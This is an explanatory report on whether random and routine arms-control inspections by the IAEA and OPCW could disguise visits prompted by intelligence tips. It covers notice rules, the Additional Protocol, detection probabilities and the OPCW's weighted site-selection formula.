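# Random and routine inspections as cover for inspections prompted by intelligence

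## Why might an inspector want to hide the reason for an inspection?

Many arms-control agreements set up an inspectorate, which has the right to visit sites in the member states and check that those states keep their promises. Inspectors make most visits under a standing programme, sometimes with sites or dates chosen at random. A few visits are prompted by a tip, which is information, usually from a state's intelligence service, that points to a particular place or activity. Going straight to that place may catch a violation, but it also shows the inspected state that somebody knew where to look. The inspectorate could avoid this by including the suspect site among sites picked at random or by routine, so that the inspected state cannot tell which visit was prompted by a tip.

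In a hypothetical case, a state has declared 100 sites, and inspectors visit ten a year, always beginning with the largest plants. In March the state moves a forbidden production line into a storage building at one of its smallest sites, which no inspector has ever asked to see. In November a team arrives and asks for that building by number.

The state can learn a lot from the request before the inspection begins. It has reason to think that information has leaked, and it knows roughly where to look for the source, because perhaps forty people knew about the building, including engineers, drivers, guards and the officials who signed the papers. It can also infer that the leak happened after March. If the line had moved again in September, a request for the old building would suggest that the inspectors' information was at least two months old. These inferences are uncertain, because a satellite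 photograph of lorries, an intercepted call, a supplier's invoice or a good guess by the inspectors could each have led to the same request, and the state has to work out which. If a second line is running elsewhere and the inspectors don't ask to see it, the state can also suppose that this line is still safe.

The state can then check each of the forty names on its list. It can tell different people different addresses for the next move and see which address the inspectors ask to visit. It can also move whatever remains and change how it hides things, using covered loading bays if it blames a satellite or couriers if it blames the telephone. The intelligence service may think the inspection was worth all this if the inspectors find the production line. If they come a day late and find an empty room, the service may have lost a source and the inspectorate will have no evidence from the visit.

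### What Iraq learned from its inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM worked alongside nuclear inspectors, and Iraq had to declare everything it held. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) describes, from the viewpoint of a former UNSCOM inspector, how the Iraqi authorities tried to gauge how much the inspectors knew and left out of their declarations whatever the inspectors had not yet found. When inspectors disproved a cover story, Iraq gave it up a little at a time. Its declarations increasingly resembled Western intelligence assessments, so Iraq was in effect telling the inspectors what they already knew.

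This is good evidence that an inspected state will study its inspectors, but weaker evidence about the choice of sites in particular, since Iraq could also learn from the inspectors' questions and the proof they presented. UNSCOM did try to protect its destinations, though. Tucker reports that teams on their way to a surprise inspection took roundabout routes to keep their Iraqi escorts guessing about the target until the last possible moment. The detours hid the destination for an hour or two, but they could not hide the reason for the inspection once the team arrived.

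The inspectorate has its own reason to hide that a tip prompted an inspection, because it needs intelligence agencies to keep sharing tips. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) writes that these agencies are better at picking up the first signs of hidden activity, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to investigate on site and confirm or disprove the allegation. Acton judges intelligence sharing critical to effective verification, though risky for both sides, and thinks it has become more common, particularly in the nuclear investigation of Iran. For the agencies, the risk is exposing their sources and methods. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that this fear often keeps states from revealing what they know about another state's violations, even when they want to. A properly equipped international organisation can ease the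 problem by analysing and acting on the intelligence while protecting it. In *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), they apply the argument to nuclear inspectorates.

Protecting intelligence usually means restricting who sees it. According to the Washington Institute, UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, let incoming intelligence go only to its chairman and the officer in charge of intelligence. Such a rule guards against leaks from inside the inspectorate. It can keep the analysis secret, but not the inspection itself, which the inspected state watches from start to finish.

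Iraq also provides an argument against hiding the reason. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* records Iraq's complaint that UNSCOM cared more about gathering intelligence, perhaps for hostile purposes, than about disarmament. UNSCOM's close cooperation with a few member states had left a strong perception that it was under American influence, and UNMOVIC concluded that an inspectorate must both be and look independent. If a state comes to believe that other states' suspicions are behind some of its routine inspections, it may trust all of them less, including the many that really are routine. Hiding the reason therefore risks some of the goodwill that makes routine inspection possible, and a state inspected under a treaty is freer to withhold that goodwill than Iraq was after its defeat.

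### Kinds of inspection

One of the two inspectorates that matter most here is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Since 1957 it has worked to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and to check that the help it gives does not serve military ends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. These inspections are part of what the agency calls safeguards.

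The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans all such weapons. Because many industrial chemicals can also be used in weapons, OPCW inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants that member states have declared.

The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, defines several kinds of visit, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* adds another. The words overlap in ways that are easy to trip over:

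- A routine inspection belongs to the normal programme and carries no allegation. At a nuclear plant the inspectors compare reports with records and check where the material is, what it is and how much there is of it.
- An unannounced inspection is a routine inspection for which the state gets no notice at all before the inspectors arrive. A short-notice inspection gives some warning, but less than usual.
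- A random inspection, in the IAEA's vocabulary, is a routine inspection on a date that chance has picked.
- A targeted inspection is one whose place or time inspectors choose because of a tip or a suspicion. This is a description of motive, and neither inspectorate has an official category for it. The IAEA's nearest equivalent is the special inspection, which goes beyond the routine effort or the routine access, and which the agency may carry out only after consulting the state.
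- A challenge inspection, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, is one that a member state openly demands at any place in another.

A single visit can be routine, random and unannounced at once. It can also be routine in form but targeted in motive, and cover depends on that combination.

A challenge inspection offers no such cover. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the requesting state has to set out its concern, the circumstances of the possible violation and all appropriate information behind the concern. It may withhold the location from the inspected state until 12 hours before the team reaches the country. Having to disclose the reason may partly explain why states have been slow to use the procedure. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an undated guide for firms that expect an inspection, notes that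 no state has yet requested or received a challenge inspection.

### A random date and a random site

An inspection programme can randomise which sites inspectors visit or when they visit, and only the first helps to hide why they picked a site. The IAEA uses "random inspection" to mean an inspection on a random date at a facility that everyone already expects inspectors to visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for former chemical weapons factories and for plants that handle the more sensitive industrial chemicals. Inspectors must time these visits so as "to preclude the prediction of precisely when" they will happen. This keeps operators from cleaning up just before an inspection.

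The Chemical Weapons Convention has the OPCW's staff choose at random which "other chemical production facilities" to inspect, with weights that make some sites more likely to be chosen than others. These facilities are the largest and least specific class of declared chemical plant.

In the invented case, suppose the inspectors keep to their list of the largest plants and let a computer choose the days. The state can't predict the visits, but a visit to the small storage building stands out as much as before. Suppose instead that the computer draws ten of the hundred sites each year, all with equal chances. The small site would then come up about one year in ten without a tip, so the state has an innocent explanation for the visit. How far that explanation should reassure it is a question of probability. Random dates still have a more modest use when a site gets a visit every year anyway,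 because only the timing could then reveal a tip. An unpredictable calendar hides the reason for choosing that day, which may matter if the tip concerned a delivery due on Tuesday.

### What cover would require

The proposal is that an inspectorate with a tip about a declared site could visit it under the ordinary programme, among sites picked at random, so that the inspected state could not tell whether a tip had prompted the visit. For this to work, three things have to be true.

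A random draw can hide the reason for an inspection only if it could have picked the site anyway. A programme that never inspects small storage buildings gives no cover for a visit to one. More seriously, a draw from a list of declared sites can never pick an undeclared one. In Iraq, the surprise inspections were meant to catch forbidden weapons and activities at undeclared sites, and several governments passed on tips about such sites. A random draw from Iraq's declared sites could not have explained those visits. Random selection can therefore provide cover for investigating violations at declared sites, such as a plant that makes something it shouldn't, but fully secret factories require special or challenge inspections.

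The inspected state cannot see how the inspectorate made the draw. If it could watch the computer run, or rerun the draw later with the same inputs, it would notice any site added by hand. States have good reason to want to check that a draw is honest, so this condition will be the hardest for them to accept.

To hide the reason for an inspection, inspectors also have to behave on site as they would on any other visit. This is hard because the host sees nearly everything. In Iraq, government escorts went on every site visit and videotaped the walk-throughs, meetings and interviews. Under the Convention, according to the UK government's guide, the host learns the inspectors' names beforehand, receives a written mandate stating the type and aims of the inspection and any special instructions, and agrees an inspection plan with the team. Teams usually have two to four people, or up to six when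 they will take samples. An extra specialist, an unusual instruction or a team that walks past the declared plant towards the storage building would spoil the cover that random selection provides.

The last condition can also conflict with the purpose of the inspection. At the "other chemical production facilities", inspections focus on the declared plants, and inspectors who want to see another part of the site to clear up an ambiguity must agree the extent of access with the host. If the forbidden production line is in a building that an ordinary visit would skip, the team may have to give up its cover to see it.

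### The official reasons for leaving things to chance

The official reasons for random selection are deterrence, fairness and economy. Deterrence is a stated aim of the inspection systems as a whole. The IAEA's model agreement with states, which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes, seeks to deter the diversion of nuclear material "by the risk of early detection". The UK government's guide also describes chemical inspections as a deterrent to anyone considering breaking the Convention. UNMOVIC thought inspections did deter Iraq, and senior Iraqis told interviewers that the inspection system had kept them from resuming forbidden work. However, that system had powers that UNMOVIC itself thought unlikely to serve as a blueprint for others. Random selection extends deterrence to more operators, since ten visits drawn at random from a hundred sites can worry all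 hundred operators rather than only the ten on a known list.

The IAEA has to keep the number, intensity, duration and timing of its routine inspections to the minimum that still makes safeguards effective, and random sampling helps by letting it make a few visits instead of many. For example, short-notice random inspections at fuel fabrication plants can replace simultaneous inspections, which are meant to stop plants from lending each other material to falsify the count.

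Fairness mattered most in the chemical negotiations. The U.S. government's analysis describes the rule for selecting "other chemical production facilities" as a compromise. Developing states wanted purely random, "non-political" selection, which would have sent most inspectors to Western plants because there were so many. The Western group, including the United States, wanted to base selection on what member states knew about particular plants of concern. The rule draws sites at random but weights the draw by geography, by what the OPCW's staff know about each plant, and by proposals from member states. The members had yet to agree on the basis for those proposals.

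None of these texts mentions hiding intelligence as a purpose. It doesn't appear in the IAEA's definitions of random, short-notice and unannounced inspections or in the Convention's rules for randomly selecting plant sites. The American commentary on those rules explains them entirely by the bargain between the two groups. It comes closest when it notes that a state may delay its formal request for a challenge inspection while inspectors are busy, so as not to risk "premature disclosure of information regarding the inspection", but the concern there is about warning the target too early.

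The idea that random selection could hide a tip-off is therefore an inference from how these systems work. The American account suggests that the negotiators saw chance and states' information as competing ways to choose a plant, rather than using one to hide the other. They argued over how much of each to have.

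## How do the IAEA's random and unannounced inspections work?

The IAEA may send inspectors to a nuclear plant without warning, although it normally gives notice. Its rights come from the inspection agreements that states sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which follow a 1972 model called INFCIRC/153, and from the Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997 and many states have accepted. The protocol opens more places to inspectors, often at shorter notice. Whether a visit prompted by a tip could pass as routine depends on which rules the inspectors use and on whether the state has declared the place.

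### Routine inspections under the basic agreement

Under paragraph 83 of the model, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, and at least a week's notice at most other plants. Enriched uranium contains a higher proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, than natural uranium does. The notice must name the inspectors, the facilities they will visit and the period of the visit. In *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, a set of slides critical of the agency, Sokolski cites these notice requirements to argue that its inspections surprise hardly anyone.

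Paragraph 84, which the slides leave out, allows the agency to make some of its routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". But the agency must take account of the plant's operating programme and, where practicable, tell the state in which general periods to expect announced and unannounced inspections. A plant manager may therefore know that a visit is likely this spring without knowing the day.

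Because paragraph 84 refers to random sampling, the agency would struggle to justify an unannounced visit under it if an informant's tip, rather than a random draw, had set the date. It would have a stronger case if the tip had only made that date more likely to be chosen in a real draw, since the paragraph does not require every date to have an equal chance. This is one possible reading of the paragraph, and an inspected state could dispute it.

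The model also limits how often inspectors can visit. They may make only one routine inspection a year at a facility that holds or handles no more than five "effective kilograms" a year. This unit weights uranium by its enrichment, so five effective kilograms can be five kilograms of plutonium or about three tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent. If inspectors make their routine inspection of such a facility in March and receive a tip about it in June, they cannot present a second visit that year as routine.

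The agency may spend more time inspecting a state that has bigger facilities. Each reactor adds up to 50 inspector-days a year to the state's total, and each plant with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium adds at least 450. An extra visit could go unnoticed in an allowance of that size. Several extra visits to one plant might not, because a state that sees "undue concentration on particular facilities" has a right to consultations about it.

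Inspectors on a routine visit may go only to agreed "strategic points" and may look at the plant's records. These are the places where, under normal conditions, inspectors can gather what they need to account for the material. In the hypothetical case of the forbidden production line, the storage building would almost certainly not be one of them. The state also has a say in who comes. The agency proposes each inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to reply, so an extra specialist could attract attention well before the visit.

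### Access under the Additional Protocol

A state that accepts the Additional Protocol tells the agency much more. It describes every building on each of its nuclear sites, with a map, and lists its uranium mines, some of its nuclear research and the factories that make certain nuclear equipment. In return inspectors get "complementary access" to places beyond the strategic points. Article 4 sets out when they may ask for it, and the answer depends on the kind of place:

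| Place | When inspectors may ask for access | What they may do there |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site | On a selective basis, without raising a question first | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation |
| Declared mines and certain declared stores of nuclear material or waste | On a selective basis, without raising a question first | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, read records |
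| Declared research sites and equipment factories elsewhere | To resolve a question or inconsistency in the state's declarations | Look around, take environmental samples, read production and shipping records |
| Any other place the agency names | To resolve a question or inconsistency in the state's declarations | Take environmental samples, with other measures only if these settle nothing |

Environmental samples are mostly swabs of dust, soil or plants, in which a laboratory can find traces of nuclear work.

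The agency must give its reasons for access in writing, but for selective access it can cite the Protocol's general purpose of assuring the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities. Inspectors who asked for access to the storage building could truthfully give that reason whether or not they were acting on a tip. Article 4 does not settle how much detail a state can insist on, so a suspicious government could press for more.

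The agency has to explain itself much more when it wants to resolve a question. It must give the state an opportunity to clear the matter up, and must do so before asking for access unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In either case, it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that opportunity. A useful question usually reveals some of what the agency knows. If the agency asks why a warehouse bought a certain type of pump, the state learns that somebody has seen the order.

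Under selective access, the agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" check what a state has declared, so inspectors cannot work through the map building by building. A state might also have grounds to object if the agency had a computer pick buildings at random from the map every month, although picking only a few would arguably still be selective. The agency can instead choose buildings by judgement, which allows it to act on a tip. These choices would hide the tip only if inspectors asked to see ordinary storage buildings fairly often.

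Inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a site for a routine inspection, they can ask to see any other place on it at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The IAEA could therefore wait until the next routine inspection to follow up a tip about, say, a storage building. The inspectors would arrive on an ordinary date, do their usual work and ask to see the building during the same visit.

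How these inspections work depends heavily on where a site ends. The European Union's version, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Safeguards Agreement* (1998), defines a site as the area that the state and the European Community have themselves marked out in their design information, plus certain service buildings next to the plant, such as waste stores. A workshop across the road may fall outside it. The same text requires states to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. An inspector who had to apply for a visa before each trip could hardly arrive unannounced.

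### Surprise visits to enrichment plants

In *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, written at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the late 1990s, Sanborn and Lu trace the IAEA's interest in random inspections to the early 1980s, when more plants were coming under inspection but the inspection budget was not growing.

Centrifuge enrichment plants were the first to get a formal scheme for random, unannounced inspections. These plants spin uranium gas in chains of machines called cascades. An operator could rearrange a cascade that makes reactor fuel to make highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), which can be a step towards a bomb. In 1983 the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which negotiated an approach to inspecting such plants, settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors enter the cascade hall without notice on random dates, on average 4 to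 12 times a year. The rate depends on the type of plant and how long the operator would need to convert the cascades.

Only the date is random in this scheme. It provides cover quite well for an inspection prompted by a tip about a cascade, because inspectors can go within days and the operator has seen similar visits before. Even a visit soon after the last one need not look odd. If the agency drew four dates a year independently, two of them would fall within a fortnight of each other in about 39 per cent of years. If the agency avoided such clusters, perhaps out of consideration for the operator, it would lose this cover for closely spaced visits.

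### Fuel plants and the mailbox

Fuel fabrication plants, which turn uranium into the pellets, rods and assemblies that go into reactors, posed a harder problem because material passes through them all year. Inspectors who come once a year to count the stock cannot check what arrived and left in between. If they come more often but on known dates, the operator can have everything in order on those days.

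The remedy was a "mailbox", which Gordon and Sanborn proposed in 1984 for cylinders of uranium at enrichment plants. When a cylinder arrives, the operator declares its contents and cannot change the entry afterwards. The operator then keeps the cylinder on hand for an agreed "residence time". The inspectorate picks its inspection dates at random from a list. The possible dates are close enough together that every cylinder will be there on at least one of them.

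Suppose a cylinder arrives on Monday and the operator has to hold it until Friday. By Monday evening the operator has recorded its weight and enrichment in the mailbox, without knowing whether inspectors will come that week. If inspectors call on Wednesday and arrive two hours later, they can weigh the cylinder and compare the result with the entry, and the operator can no longer correct a false figure. Without the mailbox, a dishonest operator could wait for the inspectors' call and record the true figures only then.

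Sanborn and Lu review the IAEA's trials of the approach at three fuel plants. In 1989 and 1990, inspectors came to General Electric's plant in the United States on random dates at two hours' notice. They measured the uranium coming in and the powder and pellets going out. They could not measure finished fuel assemblies, so they measured rods and tried to trace them into the assemblies. The trial had no working mailbox, and the agency did not meet its goal of verifying the whole flow.

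Westinghouse's American plant tested a mailbox system in 1993. The operator faxed its declarations to the IAEA and also entered them in an on-site computer that would show any tampering. Inspectors made eight random visits in about six months. The trial largely succeeded, but a small share of the items passed through the plant too quickly for inspectors to check.

The ABB Atom plant in Sweden avoided that gap in 1995 and 1996 by declaring a week's work in advance and opening almost all its material to inspection. Inspectors could reach the process within 30 minutes. They organised their checks by customer order, so the operator could have moved material from one order to another, and they lacked the resources for an adequate chance of finding defects. The trial report was still very positive about the costs and recorded that the operator favoured the method.

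In these schemes, too, the date was random and the plant was fixed. The mailbox helps an inspectorate act on a tip because it preserves the evidence. If an informant reports that the entry for a certain batch is false, inspectors can check it by measuring that batch along with several others. But they must do so within the residence time, so a tip that takes three weeks to reach them from an intelligence service will be too late for a cylinder that left after five days.

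### Could the agency draw the plants as well?

Specialists proposed early on that the agency choose plants, as well as dates, at random. In 1984 Gruemm suggested randomly choosing which of a state's similar reactors to inspect. Petit argued in 1987 that the available budgets could not sustain uniform routine inspection of all similar plants. In 1988 Markin found that inspecting a random selection of plants could detect more than spreading the same effort across all of them, as long as each visit had fixed costs such as travel.

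The obstacles to random selection were partly political. The agency considered it fair to treat every plant of a given type alike, but random selection leaves some plants unvisited. According to Sanborn and Lu, consultants who met in 1991 accepted the technical case for random selection but had practical concerns about keeping inspection plans confidential, inspectors' morale, and what the agency should report about plants that were not selected. Confidentiality matters even more when a tip prompts an inspection, since anyone who saw the plan before and after the change could identify the plant that had moved up.

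The agency came closer to such draws with "integrated safeguards", which combine the basic agreement with the Additional Protocol. It applies them in states where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Because it has more confidence in these states as a whole, it can inspect individual plants less often and rely more on random dates and short notice. At ordinary power reactors, for example, routine inspections fall from four a year to one, according to Sokolski's slides. This saves effort but provides less cover for inspections prompted by intelligence, because an extra visit is more noticeable at a reactor that expects one a year than at a reactor that expects four.

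### How likely is a random inspection to catch something?

*Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agency could use statistics to plan these visits to detect misuse, meaning the use of a declared plant for an undeclared purpose. The paper assumes that inspectors come at short notice, on random dates and at random times, and that signs of misuse last for a certain number of days, T. For any inspection plan, it derives the probability that inspectors select a facility at least once in a year and the probability that they detect misuse within T days of its start.

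A simplified calculation of the second probability, with invented numbers, shows how it behaves. Suppose that inspectors draw *n* dates a year independently, with every day equally likely, and that a visit while the signs last detects them with probability *d*. The chance of at least one detection is then

P = 1 − (1 − *d*T/365)ⁿ

If *d* is 1, so that inspectors never miss the signs when they come in time, the results are:

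| Inspections | Signs last 30 days | Signs last 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a year at one plant | 29% | 68% |
| 12 a year at one plant | 64% | 97% |
| 12 a year, shared by lot among ten plants | 9% | 26% |

With the ten plants, each visit has only a one-in-ten chance of going to the plant in question. If inspectors overlook the signs half the time, the top-left figure falls from 29 to about 15 per cent. The 30-day period is demanding but relevant, because the agency aims to detect the diversion of roughly a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran after the bombing of its nuclear sites.

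Drawing among ten plants, as in the last row, makes the inspectors much less likely to catch a particular cheat, but each plant has a 72 per cent chance of at least one visit a year. That would give some cover to an inspection prompted by a tip about any of them. This benefit depends on the plants being similar enough to belong in one draw.

Krieger and colleagues recommend the plan with the highest chance of detection unless the inspectorate has other constraints, such as a cap on visits or a wish for maximum unpredictability. Raising the chance of detection can make visits more predictable. In the same example, inspectors could pick the first of four visits at random and space the rest evenly through the year, about 91 days apart. They would almost always catch signs that last 90 days, compared with 68 per cent of the time if they chose each date independently at random. But after the first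 visit, the operator could work out the other three dates. Any visit in between would also be hard to explain, so an inspectorate that wants room to act on tips should keep its dates irregular and accept a somewhat lower chance of detection.

### Inspections in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA (2025) reports making more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, an average of a little over two per facility, although the number varies widely. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives nearly 3,000 "in-field verifications" in 191 states for 2025. These may include visits other than inspections, so the two totals do not show that inspections fell. Neither total separates random or unannounced visits from the rest. Effort is easier to judge in days. In 2021, quarantine rules added 2,136 days to inspectors' time in the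 field, more than 14 per cent of the year's total, which was therefore about 15,000 days.

The rules differ from state to state. Of the 182 states with a full inspection agreement in 2024, 137 also had the Additional Protocol in force, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), which reprints the agency's summary. In the other 45, inspectors have no general right to request access to any building on a site. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. Integrated safeguards depend on that conclusion, so random inspection is most developed in the states that the agency is least concerned about.

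Iran shows how much these inspections depend on the state's consent. Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant at the end of August, as the IAEA (2026) reported, and by November they had visited many of the facilities the attacks had spared. The agency told Iran that it would continue to give advance notice at those facilities, so these visits did not test unannounced access.

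Access then shrank again. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that an interim accord between Iran and the United States in June 2026 required inspections. But Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, also reported that an Iranian minister said there were no plans to allow them. By November inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr. Iran's stated reasons were its security and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. A government that expects its own people to sell secrets has reason to scrutinize every request for access, and choosing the date at random will do little to reassure it.

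Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 and has never let inspectors see it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A random draw could select the plant, but inspectors have no access to it. Even if Iran let them in, the long public dispute would be enough to explain a first inspection, without an intelligence tip.

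### Which tips could a routine visit hide?

A routine inspection works best as cover when the tip concerns a declared plant that is already due for one. If the tip is about something at a strategic point or in the records, inspectors can check it under the basic agreement without making an unusual request. If it is about another building on the same site, they need the Additional Protocol, and they need to ask for access to such buildings regularly so that the request doesn't stand out.

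Random selection cannot pick an undeclared place. Under the Additional Protocol, the agency can go to one only to resolve a question or inconsistency, and at first it may only take environmental samples there. If the state cannot provide access, it may offer a neighbouring location or some other means instead. To visit an undeclared place on any other terms, the agency needs a special inspection.

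The IAEA questioned Iran before visiting undeclared locations there. In 2019 it asked about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities, and gave Iran detailed information on which the questions were based, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran therefore knew what the agency suspected, and much of the reason why, before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors visited three of the four locations in 2019 and 2020, and the IAEA still found man-made uranium particles at each of them.

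Article 9 of the Protocol might provide cover for checking even an undeclared place. It allows "wide-area environmental sampling", in which inspectors collect air, water, soil or plants at points across a large area. If they chose most of the points at random, they could place another downwind of a suspect building without drawing much attention. The agency cannot ask for this sampling until its board has approved the technique and the procedures for it. The sampling would also have to detect traces outside the building, and a careful operator would try to keep any from escaping.

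## How are chemical plants drawn for inspection?

The IAEA mostly randomises the dates of its visits, but the OPCW randomly selects which plants to visit, and has done so for the largest class of chemical plants since 2000. In 2024 its inspectors visited 147 sites that a computer had picked from about 4,800. The cover this would give a visit prompted by a tip depends on the site's odds of selection, which vary enormously between plants.

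### Which plants go into the draw

The Convention lists the chemicals of greatest concern in three schedules. According to Sengupta and Hassan's *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no use outside weapons, Schedule 2 chemicals have legitimate small-scale uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals have large-scale industrial uses. The nerve agent VX is in Schedule 1. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War and now used to make plastics, is in Schedule 3.

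"Other chemical production facilities", or OCPFs, make organic chemicals that are on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. A site counts as an OCPF if it made more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in the previous year. Sites that make chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons, also count at smaller amounts, but inspectors may visit them only if one of their plants made more than 200 tonnes. The inspection threshold for Schedule 3 sites is also 200 tonnes, according to the treaty text reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

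The OPCW (2025) counted the sites open to inspection at the end of 2024 and the inspections it had made that year:

| Class | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

The treaty requires a random draw only for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. For Schedule 3 sites, the OPCW's permanent staff, the Secretariat, must weight the draw by a fair geographical spread and by what it knows about each site. The current method for OCPFs uses the same two factors and leaves out the disputed third, proposals by member states.

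A 3 per cent share means that an average OCPF could expect a visit about once in 32 years. Few plants are average, though.

### Earlier versions of the draw

At first the Secretariat drew a state and then a plant within it. According to Sengupta and Hassan, states with more plants were more likely to be drawn when OCPF inspections began in April 2000. From 2002 to 2007 every state had the same chance, so a state's only plant was a thousand times as likely to be drawn as any one plant in a state with a thousand.

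By the end of 2007 inspectors had visited 521 OCPFs and found no violations, but members were still arguing about the odds of selection. That year the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, announced a method that draws plants directly, in one step. It took effect in 2008. The version in use since 2012 comes from the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011). It kept the one-step draw but added separate pools, because members wanted more inspections at the plants most relevant to the Convention. This version is still officially an interim measure.

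### Scoring a site's relevance

The Secretariat gives every OCPF site a score for its relevance to the Convention. It developed the first version, A14, in 2000. The current version, A15, differs only in the weights for product groups, which the Secretariat revised after comparing the scores with what inspectors had seen on site. The formula is

A15 = N¹·⁵ × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
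|---|---|---|
| N | Number of plants on the site that make unscheduled organic chemicals | The number itself |
| M | The site's yearly production | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for less or more |
| G | The type of product, by product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine chemistry | 7 if at least one plant does it; otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the number of years since, divided by ten |

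A site with a single plant that makes 20,000 tonnes a year of a product in the lowest group, with no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, scores 1. A site scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7, or 1,176, if it has four plants, one of them making phosphorus compounds, produces 5,000 tonnes in the highest group, and hasn't been inspected for ten years. Medium-sized sites get the highest value for production, presumably because the largest tend to make one bulk product with equipment that is hard to adapt.

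All the data for the score come from the state's own declarations and the OPCW's inspection records. The score measures what a site could do, so it doesn't rise when an intelligence service becomes suspicious of the site. A forbidden production line inside a storage building wouldn't raise it either.

### Four pools

Each year the Secretariat takes the OCPFs it has never inspected and ranks them by score within each state. The top third in each state goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. Plants that inspectors have already visited go into pool D.

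The Director-General first sets aside some inspections for pool D. Of the rest, 85 per cent go to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C. The OPCW chose these percentages after running simulations and described them as a balance between targeting and deterrence. The pools are roughly equal in size, so on average a plant in pool A is about 17 times as likely to receive a first inspection as one in pool C.

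A plant with a low score seldom gets a visit, which makes it a plausible place to hide something but also makes a visit prompted by a tip harder to pass off as chance. The 5 per cent share means that such a plant can still be selected by chance. If the OPCW had put everything into pool A for efficiency, it would have had no innocent explanation for visiting two-thirds of the uninspected plants.

When the Secretariat divides a state's uninspected plants among the pools, it rounds the number for pool A to the nearest whole plant, rounds pool B up and rounds pool C down. A state's only uninspected plant therefore always goes into pool B, however relevant it is.

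"Mixed" sites handle chemicals from more than one class. If inspectors have already visited one for its Schedule 2 chemicals, for example, the Secretariat treats it as previously inspected in the OCPF and Schedule 3 draws too. The site can still be drawn, but less often.

### From scores to probabilities

Within a pool, half of a plant's chance comes from geography and half from its score. Suppose that a state has *n* plants in the pool, with scores that add up to *S*. The state receives two kinds of points:

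Geographic points = 1 + √*n*/2

Technical points = 1 + √*S*/2

The Secretariat divides the state's geographic points by the total for all states in the pool to get its geographic share, *g*. It does the same with the technical points to get its technical share, *t*. The state's chance of receiving any one inspection drawn from the pool is the average of *g* and *t*.

The state's plants then split these shares. They divide the geographic share equally and the technical share in proportion to their scores. For a given plant,

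Chance per draw = ½ × (*g*/*n* + *t* × A15/*S*)

In a hypothetical pool of two states, State X has 100 plants whose scores add up to 5,000. State Y has four plants that score 49 each, or 196 in all.

| | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic points | 1 + 10/2 = 6 | 1 + 2/2 = 2 |
| Geographic share | 75% | 25% |
| Technical points | 1 + 70.7/2 = 36.4 | 1 + 14/2 = 8 |
| Technical share | 82% | 18% |

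A plant in X with a score of 100 gets a hundredth of X's geographic share, or 0.75 per cent, and a fiftieth of X's technical share, or 1.64 per cent. These average about 1.2 per cent per draw. Each plant in Y gets a quarter of Y's geographic share of 25 per cent and a quarter of its technical share of 18 per cent, which average about 5.4 per cent. So a plant in Y is more than four times as likely to be drawn as the plant in X, although its score is half as high.

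The gap is wider for two identical plants. A plant in X that also scored 49 would have about a 0.8 per cent chance of being drawn, a seventh of the chance for the plant in Y. Over five draws at the same odds, the plant in Y would have a 24 per cent chance of at least one visit, and the plant in X about 4 per cent. A visit prompted by a tip would therefore have much better cover in Y, only because Y has so little chemical industry.

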